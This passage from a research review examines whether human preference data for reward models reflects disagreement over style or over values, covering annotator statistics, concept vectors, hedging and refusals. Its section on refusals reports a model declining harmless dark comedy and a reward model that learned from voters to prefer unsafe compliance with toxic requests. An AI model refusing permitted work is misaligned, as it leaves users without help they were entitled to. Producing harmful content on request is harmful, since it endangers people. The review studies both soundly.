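GPT-4o also wrote the responses to display these traits. The analysis is a reasonable check that PReF can recover preferences researchers have planted, and Shenfeld and colleagues present it as one. It isn't evidence that real people differ mainly in style, because this test could not have revealed a disagreement about religion or politics.

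The labelling procedure has its own problems. The prompt describes the responses as lying along an axis and requests the key property, so GPT-4 will probably name even an axis that mixes several properties or means nothing. GPT-4 is given only the responses at the extremes, which may differ in ways that don't apply to the responses in between. Requiring an "X vs. Y" phrase also makes every axis look like a single scale.

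A researcher can guard against much of this by testing the name on new responses. When Movva and colleagues did this, most of their PCA directions failed the test, even though a language model had described each one. Shenfeld and colleagues report no such test for the PReF names, although the match with the planted attributes gives the names some support.

### Names from concept vectors

Eldagla and colleagues started with a list of names and measured how well each one fits. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of responses meant to differ in one concept, such as confidence. For confidence, the researchers subtracted the average embedding of the unconfident responses from that of the confident ones. The result is a concept vector, a direction that should point toward greater confidence.

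They then compared eleven concept vectors with the shared direction for Community Alignment using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03 with any given vector, so even a small value can be statistically significant.

The reward model the researchers started from already had its own scoring weights, called the original head, and some of the shared direction's resemblance to a concept could come from those weights. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison after removing the part of the shared direction that lies along the original head. In the table, bold type marks the cosines in the first two columns that are too large to be due to chance.

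| Concept | Shared direction | With original head removed | Original head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | **0.077** | **0.070** | 0.252 |
| Helpfulness | **0.065** | **0.051** | 0.494 |
| Fluency | **0.062** | **0.063** | −0.042 |
| Diversity | **0.060** | **0.048** | 0.408 |
| Formatting | **0.053** | **0.043** | 0.362 |
| Repetition | **−0.041** | −0.030 | −0.394 |
| Factuality | **0.035** | 0.023 | 0.457 |
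| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.020 | −0.401 |
| Safety | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.424 |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.444 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.383 |

There are several reasons not to conclude that the learned axes are mostly about style, even though formatting, fluency and confidence pass both tests and "values" passes neither.

The eleven concepts overlap. The vectors for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction. By one measure, the eleven together are as varied as about three and a half unrelated concepts. The original head has cosines above 0.4 with helpfulness, factuality, values, safety and diversity, which suggests that several of these vectors mostly describe a generally good answer. None of the eleven is a specific value that people dispute, such as tradition or equality, so the comparison couldn't have found one.

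#### The same concept from two writers

A concept vector also depends on which model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for six of the concepts and compared the resulting vectors.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
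| Repetition | −0.248 |
| **Average** | **0.667** |

Too few examples can't explain the low average agreement between the two models' vectors. When the researchers split one model's pairs in half and computed a vector from each half, the two vectors agreed at 0.85 or better. The average is low mostly because of repetition, and would be 0.85 without it. Repetition is also the most worrying case, because both models' examples looked correct on inspection, yet their vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. A researcher could report that annotators like or dislike repetition depending on which model wrote the examples.

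With the second model's vectors, the concepts ranked in the same order by similarity to the shared direction, but the result for diversity could no longer be distinguished from chance. Eldagla and colleagues advise researchers to name the model that wrote the examples or to average over several models. Averaging would help with the concept of confidence, for which the two versions broadly agree, but it makes little sense for repetition, because an average of two conflicting definitions may match neither.

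#### A small cosine can hide a large effect

The highest cosine in the shared direction's column is 0.077, for the confidence vector. Squaring it shows that 0.6% of the direction's squared length lies along that vector. By this measure, the shared direction is neither a confidence axis nor a formatting axis. But formatting does affect votes in Community Alignment, where Movva and colleagues found a strong preference for bullet points over paragraphs.

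Cosine weights all the dimensions of an embedding equally, but responses vary far more along some than along others. In an invented example with two uncorrelated dimensions, responses have a standard deviation of 100 on the first and 1 on the second. Two directions have weights (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995). Their cosine is −0.98, so they look like opposites, but their scores have a correlation of +0.98 because almost all the variation in those scores comes from the first dimension, where their weights are equal.

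In the real data, too, two directions with a low cosine can produce strongly correlated scores. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92 and they predicted the votes about equally well. In Community Alignment, the shared direction and the original head have a cosine of 0.05, but their scores correlate at 0.75.

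A sparse autoencoder trained on the reward model's embeddings gives an equally incomplete picture. Eldagla and colleagues listed the 50 autoencoder features closest to the shared direction and the 50 closest to the original head. The lists had only one feature in common for PRISM and two for Community Alignment. This small overlap makes the directions look unrelated, even though they rank many responses alike, and it doesn't show what the features mean.

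A better way to test a name would be to score real responses along both the concept vector and the learned direction and see how closely the scores agree. For formatting, this would show whether the shared direction gives higher scores to more formatted responses, whatever the angle between the two 4,096-dimensional vectors.

### When a name is justified

A high benchmark score, a plausible description and a significant cosine all show that a direction is associated with some property. Saying that the direction *is* humour, formatting or tradition makes the stronger claim that changing this property changes the score, while changing the properties that usually accompany it does not.

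Double rewriting could test such claims directly, because each head is a small reward model. For head 9, researchers could have a language model add jokes to a set of responses while keeping them equally formal, and separately make the responses less formal without adding jokes. "Humour" would be a fair name if the jokes raised the score and the informality did not. If informality alone raised it just as much, the head would be measuring manner more generally. The same test would work for an axis that seems to concern religion. One set of rewrites would replace religious advice with secular advice while keeping the length and hedging the same, and another would change the length and hedging but keep the advice.

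None of the names discussed here has passed a test like this. Head 9 is good at picking the humorous response in one benchmark, and the shared direction in Community Alignment slightly favors text Claude writes when asked to be confident, fluent or formatted. These findings are much narrower than the claim that an axis is about style, and the evidence for calling any of these directions a value is even weaker.

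Even naming an axis correctly would not show whether people differ along it, because Luo and colleagues' heads describe differences between responses, and the shared direction represents what annotators have in common.

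## Which features individual annotators and groups disagree on

The most direct evidence of what annotators disagree about comes from Community Alignment, where Movva and colleagues estimated how much the effect of each of 31 named features varies between annotators. Annotators differ most over prose versus lists, about twice as much as over any other feature. The next four features are nearly tied, and three of them concern content.

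### How far apart individual annotators are

The table shows the five features whose slopes vary most across annotators and the five whose slopes vary least. The last column gives the estimated share of annotators whose slope has the opposite sign to the average, assuming slopes are normally distributed.

| Feature | Average slope | Slope spread (τ) | Annotators with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
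| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafted text in plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions, without an ethical or philosophical critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No economic or financial framing | 0.07 | 0.08 | 19% |
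| No culturally specific or international framing | 0.05 | 0.08 | 27% |
| Personal emotions, empathy and psychological well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Outdoor, nature-based activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Nearly one annotator in five prefers paragraphs to lists, even though prose is the least popular feature in the dataset. Movva and colleagues put the share at 18%. The average slope for prose is −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42, so zero lies 0.88 standard deviations above the average. If the slopes follow a bell curve, 19% of annotators fall beyond that point.

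The last column shows how many annotators lean against the majority, not how strongly they disagree. The share is about 39% for food and only 10% for sustainability, but almost everyone's slope for food is close to zero. An annotator one standard deviation above the average picks the response that avoids food 52% of the time, and an annotator one standard deviation below picks it 49%.

How often responses differ in layout doesn't explain prose's lead. The prose feature is active in 16% of pairs, compared with 13% for sustainability and 27% for spiritual reflections. Dividing a feature's slopes by the square root of its frequency gives its effect in the pairs where it is active, if its strength is about the same wherever it appears. As a check, this calculation gives average win-rate effects of −43, −37 and −24 points for the three features, close to the −48, −34 and −25 that Movva and colleagues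 report.

| Feature, in pairs where it is active | Chance of choosing the response that has it, one standard deviation above average | One standard deviation below average |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | 53% | 12% |
| Sustainability | 46% | 20% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | 48% | 29% |

People therefore disagree more about lists than about mentions of sustainability, even after allowing for how often each appears. But they still disagree considerably about mentions of sustainability.

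#### Layout's share of the total

The squares of the slope spreads roughly show how much of the disagreement concerns layout. The two layout features contribute 0.18 and 0.05 (0.22 in total before rounding). The other three features among the five with the largest spreads contribute 0.14, and the five with the smallest spreads contribute 0.03. The remaining 21 features must have spreads between 0.08 and 0.21, so together they contribute between 0.13 and 0.93. The total for all 31 features is therefore between 0.53 and 1.32, and layout makes up between 17% and 42% of it.

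So layout is the largest single source of disagreement among these features, but it accounts for less than half of the total. This calculation treats the features as unrelated, although the two layout features probably overlap, and some of the others may too. The remaining disagreement is not all about values, since some of it concerns subjects such as food.

Length could change the balance, but it has no slope spread because it is a control. Length and layout together would make up at least half of the disagreement if length had a spread of at least 0.28, assuming the total for the 31 features is at the bottom of its range, or at least 0.93 if the total is at the top. The lower figure is quite plausible because people notice length so easily. Manner may also be underrepresented, because the responses were fairly consistent in style and gave annotators few chances to disagree about humour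 or warmth.

The spreads don't cover prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Movva and colleagues also removed non-English conversations, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that 66% of Community Alignment's comparisons are not in English. Two standard ways of estimating τ gave feature rankings with a correlation of 0.97, so the order doesn't depend much on the statistical method. But that check used only annotators with at least 200 votes, about three times the dataset's median, and people who rate that much may have unusual tastes.

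### Why annotators disagreed in two other datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead started with pairs that annotators had disagreed on and looked for the reasons. They used MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the two responses' scores as a preference.

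The researchers developed a list of causes of disagreement by reading 100 randomly chosen cases from each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more from each to test whether they could apply the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
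|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
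| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. The four kinds of response style make up 51% of all the causes recorded for MultiPref and 67% of those for HelpSteer2. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, and it is closely related to the one feature that Movva and colleagues control for. This is a good reason to think their results understate the role of style.

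However, "response style" in this list includes some differences in content. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define verbosity as the level of detail, explanation or examples, so an annotator who prefers the longer response may want the extra examples rather than the extra words. Complexity concerns how much a reader needs to know to follow the response. A physicist and a schoolchild may prefer different explanations of Schrödinger's cat because they know different amounts of physics, not because they differ in stylistic taste or moral values.

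The list also has no category for values. The researchers drew their categories from the examples they read, so open clashes over religion or politics were probably rare among them. This may reflect the prompts and responses more than the annotators. The prompts came mainly from people's ordinary use of chatbots, and nobody had asked the models to give responses with different values. The prompts also affect which causes of disagreement appear. Refusals account for 28% of the causes in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but only 5% in HelpSteer2.

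Some disagreements about values may be classified as something else. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, while the other starts to list some. The researchers classify this as a disagreement about safety, but annotators could easily disagree because they have different views on how to treat animals.

Researchers may also attribute a disagreement to an obvious difference between two responses when something else caused it. Suppose one response is long and recommends quitting a job, while the other is short and recommends staying. A researcher will notice the lengths at once, but the annotators may have disagreed about the advice. The samples are small, too. With 100 examples, a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

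Annotators' explanations partly check guesses about their reasons. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues gave a language model 5,000 of these explanations and asked whether each mentioned any of the features active in the pair. The model found a match for 60%, compared with 33% when the researchers substituted features that weren't active. Some annotators cited layout, such as one who found a cycling route easier to follow as a list. Others cited tastes in how to live, such as one who loved the idea of an alternative lifestyle in a bohemian neighbourhood. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but these explanations show that annotators think of both kinds.

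Expertise may also contribute to disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening annotated each pair in MultiPref, and finds large disagreement between the two groups on individual pairs. Some disagreements that look like differences in taste could therefore arise because an expert sees a mistake that a crowdworker misses, or needs less explanation.

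### Lasting differences and inconsistent votes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. But when each person votes once on a pair, a split vote can't show whether people have different tastes or are just inconsistent. Asking the same people again can. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a formula for this, which compares how often two people disagree with how often one person gives different answers to the same question. With votes coded as +1 and −1, it is

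D(different people) − D(same person) = ½ × variance of annotators' average votes

where each D is the probability that two votes on the pair differ, and an annotator's average vote is what it would be over many repetitions. If everyone has the same probability of choosing a response, the variance is zero and people disagree with themselves as often as with others.

Three invented populations illustrate the formula. Each splits evenly over which of two responses is better. The middle population consists of people like Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, who are judging two responses that differ by one unit of political leaning.

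| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| People like Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev | 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| Two camps that never change their minds | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

In the middle row, people like Ana pick the left-wing response 73% of the time, so their average vote is 0.73 − 0.27, or 0.46. For people like Chloe it is −0.46. The variance of these two averages is 0.21, and half of that is 0.11, which matches the difference in the table. The two groups do have opposite political tastes, but most of their disagreement on this one pair comes from individuals voting inconsistently.

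The slope spreads are better evidence of lasting differences than a single round of votes, because each annotator's slope draws on many pairs and Movva and colleagues subtract the variation expected from chance. Repeated votes on one pair would still help identify which questions divide people.

Removing a few careless annotators probably wouldn't eliminate the inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each person's ratings vary within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset and compares that variation with a random baseline for the same person. Most annotators were more consistent than their baseline, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators to exclude.

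Ambiguity is another source of disagreement that can look like taste. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates an item's difficulty from each annotator's general tendencies and from how closely particular people's interpretations match. In its case study, ambiguity explained why some items were hard for everyone, but a good deal of the remaining variation came from the annotators and how closely their interpretations matched. This method helps distinguish confusing questions from differences between people, but it can't distinguish taste from values, because a fondness for lists and a religious conviction would both count as differences between people.

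### What divides groups

If a feature reflects people's values, votes on it should vary with characteristics such as politics or country. Community Alignment records annotators' country, age, gender, education and political orientation. For each feature, Movva and colleagues tested whether a model that gives each group its own slope fits the votes better than a model with one slope for everyone. The table lists all the differences that remained significant after they corrected for testing many features. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of an improvement in fit at least this large if the groups had the same slope.

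| Characteristic | Layout features that vary with it | Other features that vary with it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Prose instead of lists (1.8 × 10⁻⁷) | None |
| Country | Drafted text without an outline or template (1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰) | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority (2.8 × 10⁻⁶); gradual preparation before acting (3.4 × 10⁻⁵); sustainability (4.7 × 10⁻⁴); technology (1.3 × 10⁻³) |
| Education | Prose instead of lists (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) | Practical suggestions without an ethical critique (2.6 × 10⁻⁶); cultural or spiritual reflections (8.1 × 10⁻⁵); technology (7.2 × 10⁻⁴) |
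| Gender | Prose instead of lists (5.1 × 10⁻⁶) | Personal well-being and relaxation (3.9 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Politics | None | Cultural or spiritual reflections (1.4 × 10⁻¹³); sustainability (3.3 × 10⁻⁷); community and social relationships (2.0 × 10⁻⁴); technology (4.5 × 10⁻⁴); food (1.5 × 10⁻³) |

Thirteen of the 17 differences concern content, and political orientation affects none of the layout features. This is the strongest evidence in these data that some of the disagreement is about values, since politics would be unlikely to predict votes on features that captured only usefulness. It also makes sense that a preference for paragraphs varies with age and education but not with politics.

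The country results are harder to interpret because Movva and colleagues used only conversations in English, which was the usual language of the Americans but a foreign one for most of the people in France, Italy and Brazil. Someone writing in a second language might prefer an outline because it is easier to read, rather than because of national culture.

#### Significant differences can be small

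Movva and colleagues report neither the size nor the direction of these group differences, so we can't tell, for example, whether left-leaning annotators are more tolerant of sustainability than right-leaning ones, although that seems likely. A very small p-value also doesn't imply a large difference. Food is one of the two features with the smallest slope spread, so annotators hardly differ over it, yet it still varies significantly with politics.

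Such a difference might explain little of the variation between annotators, even if its p-value is very small. Suppose 800 annotators cast 100 votes each, for a total of 80,000, which is close to the number of English comparisons in Community Alignment. The annotators fall into two equal groups whose average slopes for prose differ by 0.08. A test that treats all the votes as independent gives a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, similar to the actual p-value for education. But each group's average is only 0.04 from the overall average, while individual slopes have a standard deviation of 0.42. Group membership therefore explains 0.04²/0.42², or about 1%, of the variance in annotators' slopes.

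The test in this example also exaggerates the evidence for any difference, because 100 votes from one person are less informative about a group than single votes from 100 people. A few annotators who strongly prefer paragraphs could make their whole group seem to prefer them. Allowing each annotator a separate slope raises the p-value to about 0.015, which isn't significant after correcting for testing 31 features. The group regressions that Movva and colleagues describe have no separate slopes for annotators, so their p-values are probably too small as well.

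The political difference over spiritual reflections looks more secure. In the same invented population, its p-value would correspond to a gap of about 0.10 between the groups, which would explain about 6% of the variance in slopes. The gap would remain highly significant with a separate slope for each annotator. The 6% is only a rough guide, because the real dataset may have more than two political groups of unequal size. Still, the difference seems real, with most of the variation lying within the groups.

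#### Evidence from ratings of harmful language

Research on offensive text shows that modelling individual annotators can change conclusions about groups. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed ratings of social media comments and other online text, using statistical models that allow for some people rating everything more harshly than others. In one dataset, 262 annotators had rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments. An earlier study had found that these ratings varied with demographic characteristics. Maurer and colleagues found no such overall effects, and suggest this may be because they accounted for individual annotators. They also found none in a second dataset, in which 1,385 annotators had rated hate speech.

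Groups still judge some comments differently. In the Reddit data, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Gender also affected how annotators responded to comments that named individuals, such as Trump. These effects resemble differences in slope, because they concern how strongly a group reacts to a feature rather than how harshly it rates overall.

Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. Maurer and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues (2022) in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated text in African American English as more toxic. The political groups might seem to agree if their ratings were averaged over both kinds of text.

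Ratings of offensive comments are only indirect evidence about preferences between chatbot responses, because judging whether a comment is offensive is close to making a moral judgement, unlike comparing two packing lists. But if demographic characteristics explain little of the variation in hate speech ratings, there is even less reason to expect them to explain most of the variation in ordinary preferences.

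#### Countries and regions

PRISM shows that the choice of participants can change which chatbots rank highest. Kirk and colleagues ranked its 21 models using everyone's votes, then using votes from one region at a time. Palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement could be due to chance, because rankings from small groups are noisy. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, many of the top ten models had a similar level of support.

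People in different groups also ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues tested whether demographic characteristics predicted the topics of participants' opening prompts, controlling for the instructions participants were given. They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region. A model may therefore do well in one region because it handles the topics that come up there, even if people everywhere would judge the same responses alike.

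Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences varied even within clusters of prompts that asked the same question. In one such cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. But a model's rank doesn't show whether people liked its opinions, its tone or its willingness to answer, so these results are better evidence that preferences differ than that they differ because of values.

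Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested values more directly, and began with a smaller study. About 200 people in each of five countries evaluated responses to 10 prompts and could suggest an alternative if none suited them. They also wrote their ideal responses to four more prompts. The researchers classified these answers by the values they expressed, and found that the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression dimensions were especially useful for distinguishing people's preferences. This is good evidence that values matter to some people even in everyday conversations, because participants could ask for something that no model had offered. It isn't conclusive, since the researchers had designed the 10 sets of responses to vary in values, which may have prompted people to think about values.

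In the main survey, choices along these two dimensions varied widely within each country but little between countries. A chatbot that adapted its answers to a user's country would therefore miss most of the differences in values found in the survey.

PRISM similarly suggests that one model cannot fully suit a whole population. In its representative American sample, the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but an American would still have preferred one of the alternatives more than half the time.

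## Hedging, refusal and directness, where style and values mix

Stance, which covers hedging, directness, neutrality and refusal, is the hardest of the four classes to label as style or values. A developer who trains a chatbot to say "I'm not sure, but" whenever abortion comes up has taken a view about what an assistant should do, even though the phrase looks like a manner of speaking.

### What a hedge changes

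Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. The table shows three invented answers and what would make each one mistaken.

| Answer | If eating meat is in fact acceptable | If all thoughtful people think it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Eating meat is wrong, because animals suffer for it." | Mistaken | Not mistaken |
| "Oh, absolutely! Those poor animals suffer for it, so eating meat is wrong." | Mistaken | Not mistaken |
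| "Eating meat may be wrong, because animals suffer for it, but thoughtful people disagree." | Not mistaken | Mistaken |

The second answer differs from the first only in manner, so it is true exactly when the first is. The third is only a few words longer than the first, but it drops one claim and adds another. Comparing what each answer commits the chatbot to gives the same result, without assuming that moral claims can be true or false.

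Adding that thoughtful people disagree is a moral judgement about which questions are open. Few readers object to it when the subject is eating meat, but most would object to "Slavery may have been wrong, but thoughtful people disagree", even though its tone is mild.

### How the effect changes between datasets

Movva and colleagues found such features in every dataset they studied. The table gives the estimated effect of some of them on a response's win rate, with length held constant.

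| Dataset | Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
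| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |

Directness helps on Reddit and in HH-RLHF, while definite opinions hurt in PRISM. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset and the features aren't quite the same. PRISM's annotators also disliked uncertainty when it replaced an answer. They differ from the others mainly in their reaction to opinions, probably because so many of them were asking about abortion, religion and politics. Unlike advice on fixing a bicycle, a firm answer about abortion takes sides.

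Preferences about refusal reverse more clearly between datasets. Arena's voters punished refusals more than anything else, but in HH-RLHF the response that complied with a harmful request tended to lose. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, it lost by even more, 34 points. Some of the contrast comes from the instructions, because for part of HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to pick the more harmful response, and the other one was recorded as the winner.

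Two features described as "neutral" had opposite effects in PRISM. A neutral, formal tone that avoids partisan language raised the win rate by 9 points, while a neutral, informational tone that avoids personal opinions lowered it by 8. Movva and colleagues conclude that PRISM's annotators want a chatbot to engage with controversial questions in a balanced way.

That is a fair summary of the average, but it may describe very few people. Suppose, as a simplification, that the alternative to both an opinion and a refusal to give one is a balanced answer. The PRISM figures then mean that balance beats opinion by about 54% to 46% and beats silence by about 57% to 43%. Two quite different populations would produce these results:

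- Everyone has the same mild preference for balance and votes somewhat inconsistently.
- Opinions are the first choice of 46% of annotators, silence is the first choice of 43%, and balance is the first choice of only 11%. Balance is the second choice of everyone else.

In the second population, a chatbot trained on the average would give nearly nine people in ten their second choice.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a response as neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it to a similar degree. By this definition, neutrality depends on what readers with different values make of a response, so wording alone can't establish it. In the study, 7,434 participants gave 208,152 ratings of 1,600 responses. The default responses of every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, and the lean varied by issue.

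### Why refusal is more than a tone

Arena's voters might dislike refusals because they are curt or unhelpful, or because the voters wanted the withheld content. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model had usually declined a toxic request while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the second model's response.

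Responses that avoided sexual descriptions or roleplay lost 14 points, and the effect didn't change when the researchers removed every pair in which either model explicitly refused. These voters wanted the content itself, so a politer refusal wouldn't have satisfied them.

The votes also affect the safety of models trained on them. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's data and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer the wrong answers. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Changing this small fraction of Arena's votes raised its safety score to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

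This test shows that votes about refusal affect safety. It can't show why people voted as they did, because a reward model that had only learned to penalize the way refusals sound would also fail a safety test in which the right answer is often to refuse.

Relabelling the votes is itself a decision about values. In one published example, a user asked for an interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it and the other declined because of "implied harmful acts". Many adults would call this ordinary dark comedy, and someone who votes for the story may hold a considered view about what chatbots should write. The relabelling also changed Arena's rankings substantially. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about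 66%.

#### The act, the reason and the wording

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, separate three layers of a refusal: whether the model does what the user asked, what reason it gives if it doesn't, and how it words the answer. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which declined 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and the rest cited the model's rules or its limited abilities.

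Only the third layer resembles style, and it has changed a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. A "refusal" axis learned from older votes may therefore partly measure apologies. The reasons given for refusing are often explicit moral claims. A user who votes against a refusal may disagree that the request was wrong, or may resent being told so. Li and colleagues studied only the models' outputs, so their results don't show which of these explains the vote.

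People also dislike refusals when safety isn't involved. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans rated answers to 18 factual questions. Some answers were true, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the average to 1.9 when participants saw two refusals, but made no significant difference when they saw four.

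*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also suggests that the way a chatbot responds matters more to people than what the user intended. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought it was, whereas the user's intent explained 0.04%. People reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial compliance. Arena's 31-point penalty is therefore probably a mixture of annoyance at getting no answer, which is mostly about usefulness, and a wish for material that some models won't write, which raises a question of values.

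### How people and reward models treat uncertainty

Hedging has a milder version of the same problem. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Annotators' ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with other annotators' ratings of quality. Annotators were also worse at spotting mistakes in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers' own checks found that the cautious answers had fewer.

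*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators slightly disliked expressions of uncertainty but did not favor expressions of certainty. The paper examined annotators' choices in four datasets used to train an open reward model, including Anthropic's dataset. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

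The reward model had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and uncertain openings corresponds to a preference of more than 99% for the plain one. These were fragments, not full answers, but the result suggests that a slight bias in votes can become a large one in a reward model.

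Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five models they tested preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the incorrect one plain, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

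### Can the wording be separated from the content?

Researchers who want to treat hedging as style can point to what Fein and colleagues did next. They built a concept vector for hedging from such answers, scaled it to a length of 1 and removed that direction, p, from the embedding h of each new response:

h − (pᵀh)p

The bias against hedging shrank in all five models, while their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. This suggests that a reward model's treatment of hedging is separate from its other judgements. Controlled rewriting supports the same view, since a language model can add a hedge to an answer without changing the rest. Many hedges are also just polite phrasing. "You might want to see a doctor about that" gives much the same advice as "See a doctor about that."

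One argument against separating style from values is that hedges affect whether people rely on an answer. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, participants chose whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. They relied on both confident answers and plain ones almost 90% of the time, and looked up about 90% of uncertain ones. Removing a hedge therefore doesn't make an answer neutral, because readers take a plain answer as a claim to know.

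A hedge in the right place gives people information they can use. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly.

Changing how an answer is worded can also change its content. When Hosking and colleagues asked models for a cautious tone, the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. The remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. Training a chatbot to sound less certain may have the same side effects, though a careful rewrite of its answers could avoid them.

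Fein and colleagues' results are less favourable to separation than they first appear. In their ideal ranking, a plain answer beats a hedged one if it is correct and loses to it if it is wrong. The value of a hedge therefore depends on whether the claim is true, unlike the value of bold type. In a further test, they removed directions for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") and measured the correlation between the confidence a reward model preferred and the correctness of its answers. For one poorly calibrated model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For the best calibrated one, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 because the removal also took out useful information. Removing half as much left that model's correlation unchanged.

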